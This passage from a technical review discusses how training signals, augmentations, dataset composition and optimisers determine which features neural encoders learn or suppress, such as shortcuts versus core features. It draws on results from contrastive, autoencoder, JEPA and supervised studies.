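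Shi and colleagues then used two real datasets. In Camelyon17, the task is to detect breast cancer in tissue scans from several hospitals. In FMoW, the task is to recognise the type of building or land use in satellite images from five continents. To create a shortcut, they selected training images so that the hospital or region predicted the label, either partly (a correlation of 0.5) or completely. They trained the new final layers on 10% of the shifted test images and tested them on the rest. The table gives average accuracy for Camelyon17 and worst-group accuracy for FMoW, in per cent.

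| Training data | Labels | Comparing views | Autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, as published | 86.8 | 89.8 | 86.9 |
| Camelyon17, correlation 0.5 | 81.5 | 85.7 | 86.3 |
| Camelyon17, correlation 1 | 73.4 | 80.9 | 83.1 |
| FMoW, as published | 35.6 | 29.6 | 22.8 |
| FMoW, correlation 0.5 | 32.3 | 30.0 | 20.5 |
| FMoW, correlation 1 | 25.7 | 26.9 | 18.3 |

Encoders trained with labels lost the most accuracy as the shortcut became more reliable, which fits the synthetic results. But on FMoW they were the most accurate until the correlation was complete, when encoders trained by comparing views led by only 1.2 points. The Camelyon17 results vary a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about six points for encoders trained with labels at full correlation.

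Shi and colleagues also stress that encoders trained without labels lose less accuracy when the data shift. On the published version of FMoW, accuracy fell by 37.7 points from about 73% with labels, by 9.1 points from about 39% with view comparison, and by 5.0 points from about 28% with autoencoders. The supervised encoder was still the most accurate after the shift, so a small drop isn't a reason to prefer an encoder.

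### Why other studies found little difference

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020) seem to have reached the opposite conclusion in *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*. They compared 24 supervised networks with eight contrastive ones, including three sizes of SimCLR, on distorted and altered images that people had also classified. The supervised and contrastive networks tended to misclassify the same images. Their errors overlapped as much between the two groups as within them, and far more than they overlapped with human errors.

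Geirhos and colleagues also used images with conflicting features, such as the shape of a cat with the texture of an elephant. People mostly classify these images by shape, but most of the supervised and self-supervised networks classified them by texture. SimCLR relied on texture less often, in 58% to 61% of its decisions, about the same as one of the supervised networks. It was also more robust to some distortions, such as random noise and low contrast. The researchers could not tell whether its training loss or its augmentations were responsible.

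Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, separated the effect of the training objective from that of the augmentations. They measured shape bias, the share of decisions that followed shape among those that followed either shape or texture. A ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 21.9% when trained with labels, 37.0% when trained with SimCLR, and 40.4% when trained with labels and SimCLR's augmentations. In this comparison, the augmentations account for SimCLR's advantage. Exemplar training, an older method that also pulls views of the same image together, gave a shape bias of only 14.4%, so training without labels does not reliably reduce texture bias.

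These studies and that of Shi and colleagues measure different things. Both earlier groups trained their final layers on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where shape and texture usually agree, so their results show which feature the classifier uses. When Shi and colleagues trained final layers on the original images, their encoders also looked alike, even though some represented the hard feature far better.

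A texture-biased network can still represent shape. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith trained linear probes on the last convolutional layer of a supervised AlexNet, using images whose shape and texture conflict. The probes classified shape with 77.9% accuracy and texture with 65.6%, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

Shi and colleagues also disagree with Robinson and colleagues about how well contrastive training resists shortcuts. They attribute the disagreement to Robinson and colleagues not accounting for bias in the final layer. That can't explain every contrastive failure, because SimCLR's encoder lost the small digit on MultiDigits even though the probes that Chen and colleagues used had no shortcut to take. Resistance to shortcuts more likely depends on how much the easy feature reveals about each picture. The colours in CdSprites sort the images into only three groups, so the encoder has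 to find other differences between images. By contrast, a large handwritten digit in MultiDigits can nearly identify its picture.

### What reconstruction keeps

An autoencoder combines an encoder $f$ with a decoder $g$, which rebuilds the input from the representation. The usual loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(f(x)) - x\rVert^2.$$

A reconstruction loss adds up the errors over all pixels. If a stamp and a photograph occupy separate parts of an image, reproducing the stamp perfectly does nothing to reduce the error on the photograph. An easy feature therefore can't complete the task by itself, although it can under cross-entropy or InfoNCE. This probably explains why the random bits that ruined contrastive training on MNIST had little effect on Chen and colleagues' variational autoencoder of the same size.

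The two features still have to share limited space in the representation, however. *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) argues that reconstruction fills this space with the wrong ones. A linear autoencoder with $K$ dimensions keeps the $K$ directions in which the pixels vary most, because its error equals the variance of the directions it drops. Suppose the brightness of the background has a variance of 50, the digits 9 and the dog's outline 1. An autoencoder with two dimensions drops the outline and has an error of 1. Dropping the digits instead would leave an error of 9, so it keeps them whether or not they are useful for a later task.

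Balestriero and LeCun tested which directions of pixel variance matter for recognition by filtering the photographs in TinyImagenet, a reduced version of ImageNet, before training a classifier on them. The classifier reached 45% accuracy using only the highest-variance directions, which explained 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% using only the lowest-variance directions, which explained 20%. Deep autoencoders learned the high-variance directions first and the more useful low-variance directions much later.

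A low reconstruction error does not show that a representation contains the useful directions. In one study, researchers trained pairs of ResNet-34 autoencoders on ten ImageNet categories, adding a classification loss to one of each pair. At the same reconstruction error, classification accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%.

Reconstruction and recognition conflict more on some images than on others. Balestriero and LeCun calculated that the two agree well on images without backgrounds, even when the representation has only 20% as many dimensions as the input. On TinyImagenet, the two agreed fully only when the representation had as many dimensions as the input. MNIST digits have no background, so the result with the variational autoencoder comes from a favourable case. The autoencoders' poor results on FMoW are what one would expect from this theory.

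Shi and colleagues explain those FMoW results differently, suggesting that autoencoders waste capacity on fine detail. Balestriero and LeCun's account implies that autoencoders learn fine detail last, because the directions with the most variance in natural images are mostly coarse patterns. Neither group tested its explanation on FMoW.

Training an autoencoder to reconstruct hidden parts of each image from the rest, as masked autoencoders do, changes what it learns. Balestriero and LeCun prove that, for linear autoencoders, adding Gaussian noise to the input makes no difference to later recognition, while masking can help. They note that masking raises a masked autoencoder's accuracy on ImageNet from about 50% to 74%. However, the best size for the hidden patches varied between datasets, and most forms of masking made recognition of handwritten Arabic digits worse. Choosing the mask therefore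 requires some knowledge of the later task.

### Predicting representations instead of pixels

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts the representation of one part of the data from another part, such as the next video frame from the current one. For successive observations $x_t$ and $x_{t+1}$, a common loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(f(x_t)) - f(x_{t+1})\rVert^2 + \lambda R,$$

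where $f$ is the encoder and $g$ is now a predictor. The term $R$ keeps the representations varied, since otherwise the encoder could predict perfectly by giving every input the same vector. Other versions prevent this by using a slowly updated copy of the encoder to produce the targets. BYOL uses the same device to compare two views of an image.

A JEPA can leave out details that it can't predict. Littwin, Saremi and colleagues (2024), in *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features*, compared this approach with masked autoencoders in deep linear networks. *CaMBRAIN* (2026), a paper on recordings of brain activity, restates their theorems using the coefficient

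$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}[xy]}{\mathbb{E}[x^2]},$$

where $x$ is a feature's value in the visible input and $y$ its value in the target. A noisy feature varies a lot but predicts the target poorly, so its $\rho$ is close to zero. The deeper the network, the more strongly a JEPA suppresses such features, and the more its order of learning favours a high $\rho$. For features with the same $\mathbb{E}[xy]$, the order in which a masked autoencoder learns them barely depends on $\rho$.

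*Drive vs. Decay* (De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reports a related result for the start of training. In its linear model, the representation grows out of collapse along the directions that carry over best from the visible part of the input to the whole.

This preference filters out noise, but it also favours a stable shortcut. A digit that stays the same from frame to frame has a $\rho$ of 1. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal et al., 2022) demonstrated the problem with short videos of a moving dot. JEPAs learned the dot's position when the background changed in every frame, but failed when each video kept one background throughout. Reconstruction still worked with a fixed background unless the background was much brighter than the dot. An encoder that copies a fixed background predicts the next representation perfectly, and its representations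 still vary between videos, so it can minimise the loss without representing the dot.

In another test, each video contained three dots. One moved according to known commands, one moved unpredictably and one stayed still. The models predicted representations for the rest of the video from the first frame and the commands. The table shows the error of linear probes for each dot's position in a unit square. VICReg is a loss that keeps the dimensions of the representation varied and uncorrelated.

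| Training | Commanded dot | Unpredictable dot | Stationary dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA with VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| JEPA with SimCLR's loss | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Supervised | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| Untrained network | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |

The JEPAs located the stationary dot well but not the commanded one, even though the commands made its movements predictable. With VICReg, the error for the commanded dot was higher than in an untrained network. Reconstruction learned to locate both dots. No method could follow the unpredictable dot after the first frame, so an error of about 0.18 is probably close to the best possible. Sobal and colleagues suggest that a JEPA trained on videos from a car might likewise learn the clouds and ignore the traffic, but their evidence comes from toy videos.

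Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, cite newer examples. In one, a small fixed pattern took over most of the representation. In another, a model of the video game Pong encoded the slowly changing score and suppressed the ball. But they argue that slowness alone does not decide what a JEPA keeps, because one feature can help to predict another. In their theory, an ideally trained encoder chooses the set of features $S$ that maximises

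$$I\left(Y_t(S);\, Y_{t+1}(S)\right),$$

the information that the set's current values $Y_t(S)$ carry about its next values. Only sets that exactly fill the space in the representation are eligible.

Suppose a representation has room for two binary features. A traffic light changes at random, a cyclist's next move depends only on the light's current colour, and a cloud keeps its shape from one frame to the next 90% of the time.

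| Set of features | Information about its own next values |
|---|---|
| Cloud and light | 0.53 bits |
| Cloud and cyclist | 0.53 bits |
| Light and cyclist | 1 bit |

Only the cloud is predictable from its own past, but the best set leaves it out. With a second, independent cloud of the same kind, the two clouds together would provide 1.06 bits and replace the light and the cyclist in the best set. In controlled image sequences, Levy and colleagues found that an unpredictable feature became easier to decode when it helped to predict others. Adding a loss for reconstructing one feature could also strengthen a second feature, if the first helped to predict the second's next values.

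### Choosing a training signal

If an easy feature predicts the label almost perfectly but reveals little else about each picture, it is better to train the encoder without labels, then train a final layer on images where that feature doesn't predict the label. If the easy feature nearly identifies each picture or stays constant through each video, training with labels for the hard feature is safer, and reconstruction is worth trying on simple images. The comparisons between labels and contrast used convolutional networks from 2022 or earlier, so the probes are worth repeating before choosing between current encoders.

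| Training signal | Tends to keep | Tends to drop | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Easy features that predict the label | Hard features that always coincide with an easy one | Strong on synthetic images, mixed on tissue scans and satellite images |
| Contrast with negatives | Easy features that survive augmentation and tell pictures apart | Hard features, once an easy one nearly identifies the picture | Strong on synthetic images, limited on ordinary photographs |
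| Comparing views without negatives (BYOL, SimSiam) | Much the same as contrast | Much the same as contrast | Moderate for what they keep; preliminary for what they drop |
| Predicting representations over time (JEPA) | Stable features, and features that predict each other | Fast or unpredictable features that help to predict nothing else | Consistent, but mostly from toy videos and simplified theory |
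| Reconstructing pixels | Features that account for much of the pixel variance | Low-variance features, especially in images with backgrounds | Good: linear theory and experiments on several image datasets |
| Reconstructing masked images | More of what recognition needs than plain reconstruction keeps | Varies with the mask and the dataset | Moderate: large gains on ImageNet, but harm on some simple images |

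## Choosing augmentations and training data

In contrastive training, an easy feature can identify the positive only if it matches across the two views of a picture, so an augmentation that changes the feature separately in each view makes it less useful. The random 15-bit code from earlier can by itself reduce the loss from 6.93 nats to 0.03 with 1,024 candidates. If an augmentation independently erases the code from each view half of the time, both views show it in only a quarter of the pairs, and the code alone can reduce the loss only to about 5 nats. To reduce the loss much further, the encoder has to learn about the dog. Xue and colleagues also advise using augmentations of this kind, based on their theorem about views that leave an irrelevant feature intact.

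### Colour distortion in SimCLR

SimCLR's colour distortion works this way, making it harder for a network to match two crops of one photograph by their colour histograms. It randomly changes each view's brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, and turns some views grey. *Bootstrap your own latent* (2020), the paper that introduced BYOL, reports the effect of leaving out individual augmentation steps. The table shows linear probe accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent.

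| Augmentations | SimCLR | BYOL |
|---|---|---|
| All | 67.9 | 72.5 |
| Without blur | 65.2 | 71.2 |
| Without colour changes | 63.7 | 71.8 |
| Without greyscale | 61.9 | 70.3 |
| Without colour changes or greyscale | 45.7 | 63.4 |

Removing both colour augmentations lowered SimCLR's accuracy by 22 points, far more than removing either one alone, so each seems to block much of the shortcut by itself. BYOL's accuracy fell by only 9 points, perhaps because it doesn't have to distinguish images from negatives and so gains less from the colour histogram.

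In the original SimCLR experiments, Chen and colleagues increased the strength of colour distortion from one eighth to full strength. Accuracy rose from 59.6% to 63.2% for SimCLR but fell from 77.0% to 75.7% for a network trained on labels. With AutoAugment, a set of augmentations tuned for supervised training, the supervised network reached 77.1% and SimCLR only 61.1%. Stronger distortion probably helped only SimCLR because a colour histogram identifies a photograph much better than it identifies an object class.

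Colour distortion also needs cropping to work well. *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) cites SimCLR accuracies of 56.3% with both augmentations and 18.8% with colour distortion alone. If the two views show the same crop, they have the same layout, and the model can match them by layout alone.

### What two views should share

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, proposed a general principle: two views should share what the later task needs and as little else as possible. Formally, the best views $v_1$ and $v_2$ of an input $x$ solve

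$$\min_{v_1, v_2} I(v_1; v_2) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(v_1; y) = I(v_2; y) = I(x; y),$$

where $y$ is the label in the later task and $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another.

Suppose the later task is to tell dogs from trucks, which are equally common, and each photograph contains only its object class and a 15-bit code. Two views that both show the class and the code share 16 bits, but the task needs only the one bit that gives the class. Ideal views would share only that bit. If a crop cuts the dog out of one view, the views share too little, and training does not encourage the encoder to represent the dog.

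Tian and colleagues prove that such views give the best representation if the encoder keeps everything the views share and nothing else. A network that suppresses a feature breaks this assumption, so it may fail to learn a feature that the views share.

In one experiment, the two views were 64-pixel-wide patches from the same high-resolution photograph. As the researchers moved the patches further apart, the views shared less information, and accuracy on two other image collections rose, peaked at an offset of 128 pixels, and then fell. Accuracy followed the same pattern when they varied the strength of colour distortion or cropping on ImageNet. Finding the best setting requires labelled examples from the later task.

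Another experiment used the original version of Colorful-Moving-MNIST, which consists of videos of a handwritten digit moving across a fixed photograph. The first view was a series of frames. The second was a single image that matched a later frame in some of three factors (the digit, its position and the background), with the others chosen at random. The table shows how well linear classifiers recovered each factor.

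| Factors the views share | Digit accuracy | Background accuracy | Position error in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 83.2% | 11.4% | 13.6 |
| Position | 42.1% | 12.4% | 4.0 |
| Background | 11.4% | 48.3% | 16.1 |
| Digit and position | 85.5% | 11.1% | 13.7 |
| Digit and background | 11.8% | 46.1% | 16.3 |
| All three | 11.2% | 43.7% | 16.2 |

The encoder learned almost nothing about the digit whenever the views shared the background. When the background varied, it learned the digit, but this suppressed what it learned about the digit's position. Removing one easy feature can therefore lead the encoder to learn the next easiest at the expense of others.

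### Hiding a feature some of the time

Tian and colleagues' principle assumes a single later task, but an encoder for many tasks may need to represent both the dog in a photograph and a digit drawn over it. In *Feature Dropout*, Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues (2022) trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10 photographs overlaid with four copies of a digit. They replaced the usual augmentations with a viewmaker, a second network that learns to make the contrastive task harder by altering the pictures within a fixed limit. The viewmaker learned to draw over the digits but left them readable in some views.

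On photographs with overlaid digits, the viewmaker raised object accuracy from 58.8% to 69.3% and digit accuracy from 86.7% to 94.3% compared with the usual augmentations. On photographs without digits, it did slightly worse than the usual augmentations (84.5% against 86.2%), so its views were not better in general. With overlaid letters, letter accuracy rose from 94.1% to 96.9%, but object accuracy fell from 74.8% to 71.9%.

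Tamkin and colleagues also analysed a linear model, in which adding noise to the easiest feature can help the model learn other features faster. A feature that appears in both views only some of the time can still lower the loss, so training still encourages the encoder to keep it. The digits still reduced object accuracy by 15 points compared with plain photographs.

### What augmentation costs

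People can only design an augmentation against a shortcut they know about. SimCLR's standard augmentations, for example, did not remove the random bits in RandBit. Learned augmentations reduce this problem but can remove too much. Tian and colleagues trained a network to transform an image's colour channels so that the two views shared as little information as possible. Without labels, it usually removed useful information too, and results varied widely between runs. Using 5,000 labelled images to protect that information gave 86.0% accuracy, compared with 81.5% for ordinary red, green and blue channels. A standard colour space that separates brightness from colour gave 86.6% without a learned transformation.

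An augmentation also removes information about the feature it varies, which hurts later tasks that need that information. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, added random rotations to MoCo's augmentations. Accuracy at telling which way up a picture was fell from 61.1% to 43.3%, and accuracy at recognizing objects fell from 81.0% to 79.4%. Rotating both views by the same angle hardly helped.

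One remedy gives the network several output spaces during training. In one of them, the positive has the same rotation as the anchor but different colours, and differently rotated views of the same picture serve as negatives. The shared encoder then has to represent rotation. This method reached 65.2% accuracy on rotation and 80.2% on objects.

*Rethinking the Augmentation Module in Contrastive Learning* (2022) reports that colour distortion helps with most ImageNet categories but harms the recognition of flowers. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026), robots trained with indiscriminate colour changes succeeded in 50.0% of attempts at a task that required telling red from pink, compared with 82.5% for a method that preserved more colour information. Blur, another standard augmentation, can also be harmful. In *Self-Supervised Learning of Plant Image Representations*, Moummad et al. (2026)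 found that adding it to one set of augmentations lowered SimCLR's score on 4,271 plant species from 10.35 to 8.76.

Larger training runs may need fewer augmentations. In *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024) studied DINOv2, which trains a network to match a slowly updated copy of itself across views and to fill in masked patches. DINOv2 reached 84.0% on ImageNet when trained on the larger ImageNet-22k collection with only cropping and masking. Leaving out the other augmentations also improved results on five of six satellite and medical datasets, by 0.2 to 2.5 points.

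The researchers also applied the same colour changes to both views, which adds variety without teaching the network to ignore colour. This worked almost as well as changing each view separately. They conclude that, at this scale, augmentations help mainly by adding variety. But DINOv2 uses a different loss from SimCLR, and these photographs had no digits stamped on them, so the results don't show that cropping alone would keep a stamped digit from suppressing other features when the digit remains visible after cropping.

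### The composition of an unlabelled dataset

The training examples determine what an encoder has to tell apart. In Tonmoy's audio study, training on a small set of clips in which actors repeated the same sentences restored the suppressed emotion feature, while training on a larger set with varied captions did not.

Tonmoy measured how often a clip had exactly the same caption as another clip in a random sample of 128. This measurement requires no training. The rate was 3.8% for the larger dataset and 55.6% for the actors' clips, which had only 374 different captions.

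Two experiments on the larger set tested whether shared captions make the encoder learn emotion. In the first, Tonmoy filled each batch with clips from similar scenes. The captions became more alike but remained distinct, and emotion accuracy was 22.2%, compared with 23.1% for random batches. In the second, the experiment with less varied captions, Tonmoy used only 16 short descriptions of the emotion, such as "Speech with an angry tone", so that 98% of clips shared a caption with another clip in the batch. Emotion accuracy rose by 8.9 points, and keyword accuracy fell slightly, from 93.0% to 90.3%.

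Tonmoy attributes the improvement to the identical captions. But the new captions also left out the scene, so the clip and its caption had little in common except emotion. Tian and colleagues' principle would predict the same improvement from that change.

The effect was much smaller on improvised speech, where emotion accuracy rose from 20.4% to 22.3%. All experiments used one base model, and the comparison between the two sets of clips came from single runs. Tonmoy suspects, but has not tested, that mixing the actors' clips into a large natural dataset would weaken their effect, because the encoder could again distinguish most clips by their scenes.

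### Counterexamples in labelled data

The most useful examples to add to a classifier's training data are those in which the shortcut predicts the wrong label. Benchmarks contain few of them. According to *SAGE* (2026), the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds include 184 landbirds over water and 56 waterbirds over land. The background therefore matches the bird in 95% of the images.

One remedy is subsampling, which discards images until all four groups are the same size. On Waterbirds, that would leave only 224 images. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) reports that a large network trained on a subsampled CelebA reached 84.9% accuracy on its worst group and 88.9% on average. Increasing network size improved worst-group accuracy with subsampling, but reduced it when the researchers kept all the images and gave rare groups more weight in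 the loss. This fits Puli and colleagues' finding that networks can memorise the exceptions.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that simple balancing matched the best specialised methods of the time. Group labels mattered more for choosing between trained models than for training them. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) describes a way to find likely counterexamples automatically. In a single run on one dataset, Waterbirds, sampling them more often raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, even though the method flagged about twice as many images as it should have.

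Subsampling also discards examples of the core feature. Marty and colleagues' formula can illustrate the problem. Suppose 5% of 100,000 photographs carry the wrong digit. The digit rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and adds 0.286 bits per label, while the dog rule takes 61,000 bits to describe and adds none. Guessing takes no description but adds one bit per label. The table shows the total number of bits for each rule.

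| Training set | Guessing | Digit rule | Dog rule | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 100,000 photographs | 100,000 | 29,600 | 61,000 | Digit |
| Balanced subsample of 10,000 | 10,000 | 11,000 | 61,000 | Guessing |
| Original plus 90,000 counterexamples | 190,000 | 191,000 | 61,000 | Dog |

The subsample removes the shortcut, but is too small for the ideal learner to learn about dogs from scratch. Adding counterexamples solves both problems.

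Balancing the data can keep a network from learning the intended task, even when the dataset stays the same size. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small Transformers to decide whether the sum of five numbers was odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. When the shortcut matched the label in half of the examples, and so carried no information about it, none of 30 two-layer networks learned the task. When it matched in 90%, 23 of the 30 did. The pattern reversed for single-layer networks, where 10 of 30 learned the task on balanced data and none did at 90%.

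Chou and Hoang suggest that the larger networks learned the shortcut first, and that the exceptions then dominated the gradient and pushed the networks towards the sum. Their evidence for this mechanism is correlational. They also counted a run as successful if it reached perfect accuracy at any check, and with stronger weight decay, 15 of 21 successful runs later lost that accuracy. The experiment is a reason to check that a network trained on balanced data has learned the core feature, but it is weak grounds for leaving a real dataset unbalanced.

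If the shortcut always matches the label, the training data contains no counterexamples to sample more often. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) selected chest X-rays so that the diagnosis always matched the direction the X-ray was taken. A classifier reached 97.9% accuracy on validation images with the same pattern and about 40% when the pattern was reversed. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, a fixed patch had misled the network about one class. Examples chosen to correct that error worked better than the same number of general examples.

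When real counterexamples are hard to collect, an image generator may be able to supply them. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes one that edits an X-ray to look as if it had been taken from the other direction. Adding the edited images to the training data made classifiers rely less on direction without making them worse at detecting fluid around the lungs. For this approach to work, the generator must leave the signs of disease intact.

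### A procedure for choosing views and data

1. List everything that two views of one example share, including colour histograms, borders and watermarks. For labelled data, list everything that tends to coincide with the label.
2. Rank these features by how easily a network can extract them, for instance by probing an untrained network. For contrastive training, also estimate how many examples each feature can tell apart.
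3. If no later task needs an easy feature, remove it or vary it between views. If a later task might need it, hide it in only some of the views. If no augmentation can change it, change the dataset. Contrastive training needs examples that share the easy feature but differ in the hard one, like the actors' repeated sentences, and supervised training needs counterexamples.
4. Train again and probe for every feature on the list, including those the augmentations may have damaged. If another easy feature has taken over, as the digit did in Tian and colleagues' videos, repeat step 3 for that feature.

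## Choosing the optimiser

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual optimiser for image classifiers, moves the weights in proportion to the gradient on a batch of examples. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Muon, a newer optimiser used by the developers of the language model DeepSeek-V4, treats each layer's gradient as a matrix and evens out the sizes of its components. All three can fit the same training data, but they learn features in different orders and can end up relying on different ones.

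### Why gradient descent learns strong features first

The clearest account of this order comes from deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear steps between them. These networks can compute only linear functions, but their training resembles that of ordinary networks because their layers multiply one another. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) sets out the theory for two layers trained on squared error.

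The relation between inputs and targets splits into separate components, each linking one direction in the input to one direction in the target. A component's strength $s$ is the covariance between the two. In the simplest case, the input directions are uncorrelated and vary equally, and the network fits the data best when its total weight on each component equals $s$. That total is the product $\sigma = uv$ of a first-layer weight $u$ and a second-layer weight $v$. If the training steps are very small, gradient descent changes them at the rates

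$$\frac{du}{dt} = v\,(s - uv), \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = u\,(s - uv).$$

Each rate contains the other weight as a factor. When both weights are close to zero, both gradients are tiny, however large the error $s - uv$ is. Weights that start out equal stay equal, which gives

$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt} = 2\sigma(s - \sigma), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{s}{1 + \left(\frac{s}{\sigma(0)} - 1\right)e^{-2st}}.$$

The total weight first grows exponentially at a rate of $2s$, then levels off at $s$, so learning a component takes time roughly proportional to $1/s$.

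Once the network has learned a strong component, that component no longer contributes error, and the weights on a weaker one may still be too small to produce much gradient. The loss then plateaus because the network is near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero although the loss would fall if the weights on the weaker component grew.

### Learning every component at the same rate

Spectral gradient descent is a simplified form of Muon. It breaks each layer's gradient matrix into components, sets the size of every nonzero component to 1, and takes a step in the resulting direction. Muon approximates this operation and adds momentum, which averages gradients over recent steps. In *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025) showed that spectral gradient descent learns all components at the same rate until each reaches its final value.

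In the two-layer network, $u$ and $v$ now both grow at a speed of 1, whatever the strength of the component. Starting from almost zero, the total weight is

$$\sigma(t) = \min(t^2, s),$$

so the network finishes learning a component at time $\sqrt{s}$. The weaker components finish first, because they have less far to go.

The table compares the two methods on a network with one component of strength 4 and one of strength 1. Gradient descent starts with a total weight of 0.001 on each component.

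| Time | Gradient descent, s = 4 | Gradient descent, s = 1 | Spectral, s = 4 | Spectral, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.007 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 3.90 | 0.02 | 2.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.75 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 0.99 | 4 | 1 |

Times are comparable only within each method, since the learning rate means something different in each. Under gradient descent, the strong component reaches half its final value at time 1.04 and the weak one at time 3.45. The ratio of these times is 3.3 instead of 4 because the weak component starts closer to its final value. The removable part of the loss falls from 8.5 to about 0.5 by time 1.5 and is still 0.45 at time 2, a plateau that spectral gradient descent does not have. Stopping gradient descent on this plateau would give a network with 98% of the strong component and 2% of the weak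 one.

Both methods end with the same weights, so in this model the optimiser matters only if training stops early. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues found a similar pattern in trained networks. They coloured handwritten digits so that colour matched the label in 99% of the training images. Muon did better than two other optimisers on test images with the wrong colour, especially early in training. It also did better on the rare classes of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 when the common classes had 20 times as many examples.

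Equal steps also have a drawback. When a component is almost learned, its gradient is small and mostly noise, but spectral gradient descent still scales it up to full size. In simulations by Dragutinović and colleagues, the learned weights kept oscillating around their final values, even with momentum.

### The same pattern in other architectures

Nonlinear networks can also learn in stages. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) explains this by counting how many units a network effectively uses. A unit can be a hidden neuron, a convolutional filter or an attention head, the part of a Transformer that combines information from different positions.

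If two units in a layer have identical weights, they receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and act as one unit. In many architectures, a unit whose weights are all zero also stays at zero. A wide network can therefore behave like a narrower one. When the narrower network reaches its minimum loss, the gradient is zero for the wide network too, even if the spare units could lower the loss further. Starting from small weights, gradient descent often passes close to a series of these zero-gradient points and brings one or a few more units into use each time. As a result, a linear network learns functions of increasing rank, and a network of ReLU units learns functions with more and more kinks.

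The delay between stages comes from the data in linear networks, where some components are stronger than others, and mainly from the random starting weights in simplified attention layers. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the effect of starting weights with the equation $dv/dt = v^2$, in which a larger weight grows disproportionately faster. If the weights of two heads start at 0.010 and 0.008, the first reaches 1 at time 99, when the second is only 0.038.

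The two causes lead to different predictions, which simulations confirmed. Making all components equally strong removed every plateau except the first in linear networks, but only shortened the plateaus in linear attention. Adding heads also shortened the plateaus in linear attention, while adding units to a linear network had little effect. Larger random starting weights shortened the plateaus in both, so the scale of the starting weights also affects how strictly a network learns one thing at a time.

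Networks with tanh units generally don't follow this pattern, and neither do networks with large random starting weights. Zhang and colleagues' analysis of learning covers only two-layer networks, although their simulations of deeper ones often showed the same stages. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) proved a weaker result for deep ReLU networks in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, about how gradient descent leaves its starting point near zero. Along the best escape direction, one component dominates the weights of the deeper layers, and its dominance grows with depth.

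### Steps in training without labels

Training by comparing views can produce the same steps even with a single layer. Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, analysed a linear encoder trained with Barlow Twins. This loss makes each output dimension agree between two views and keeps different dimensions uncorrelated. In simplified form it is

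$$L = \lVert C - I \rVert^2,$$

where $C$ contains the correlations between the outputs for the two views and $I$ is the identity matrix.

For each independent feature, let $\gamma$ be the average product of its values in the two views. It is large if the feature varies a lot between pictures and stays the same between views. If the encoder gives the feature a weight $a$, that feature contributes $(1 - \gamma a^2)^2$ to the loss. The weight stays small until about

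$$t = \frac{-\ln\left(a(0)^2\,\gamma\right)}{8\gamma},$$

and then rises quickly to $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$. The waiting time is again roughly proportional to one over the strength. The loss falls by 1 at each step.

Suppose in the stamped photographs the digit has $\gamma = 1$, the object has $\gamma = 0.25$, and both weights start at 0.001. The encoder learns the digit at about time 1.7 and the object at about time 7.6. If the encoder has only one output dimension, it never learns the object, because the digit already occupies that dimension. In general, an encoder with $d$ dimensions keeps the $d$ strongest features, which is also the minimum-norm solution.

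The formula also shows how an augmentation changes the order of learning. If the augmentation erases the digit from each view independently with probability 0.5, the digit's $\gamma$ falls to 0.25, and the encoder learns the digit and the object at about the same time.

Simon and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 encoders on ordinary photographs with SimCLR, Barlow Twins and VICReg. With small starting weights, the representations gained dimensions one at a time, in clear steps. With standard settings, the steps were less distinct, and Barlow Twins and VICReg may have learned a few dimensions together. Even so, at any moment most dimensions had grown either fully or hardly at all, and a significant fraction were still small late in training. They did not immediately see the pattern with BYOL.

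These experiments support the general idea of stepwise learning better than they support the exact formula. A version of the theory adapted to the trained networks predicted a little over half of what the embeddings encoded, compared with 2.5% for a random guess. The experiments did not identify which visual features each step added, so they don't show directly that a network learns a stamped digit before a dog.

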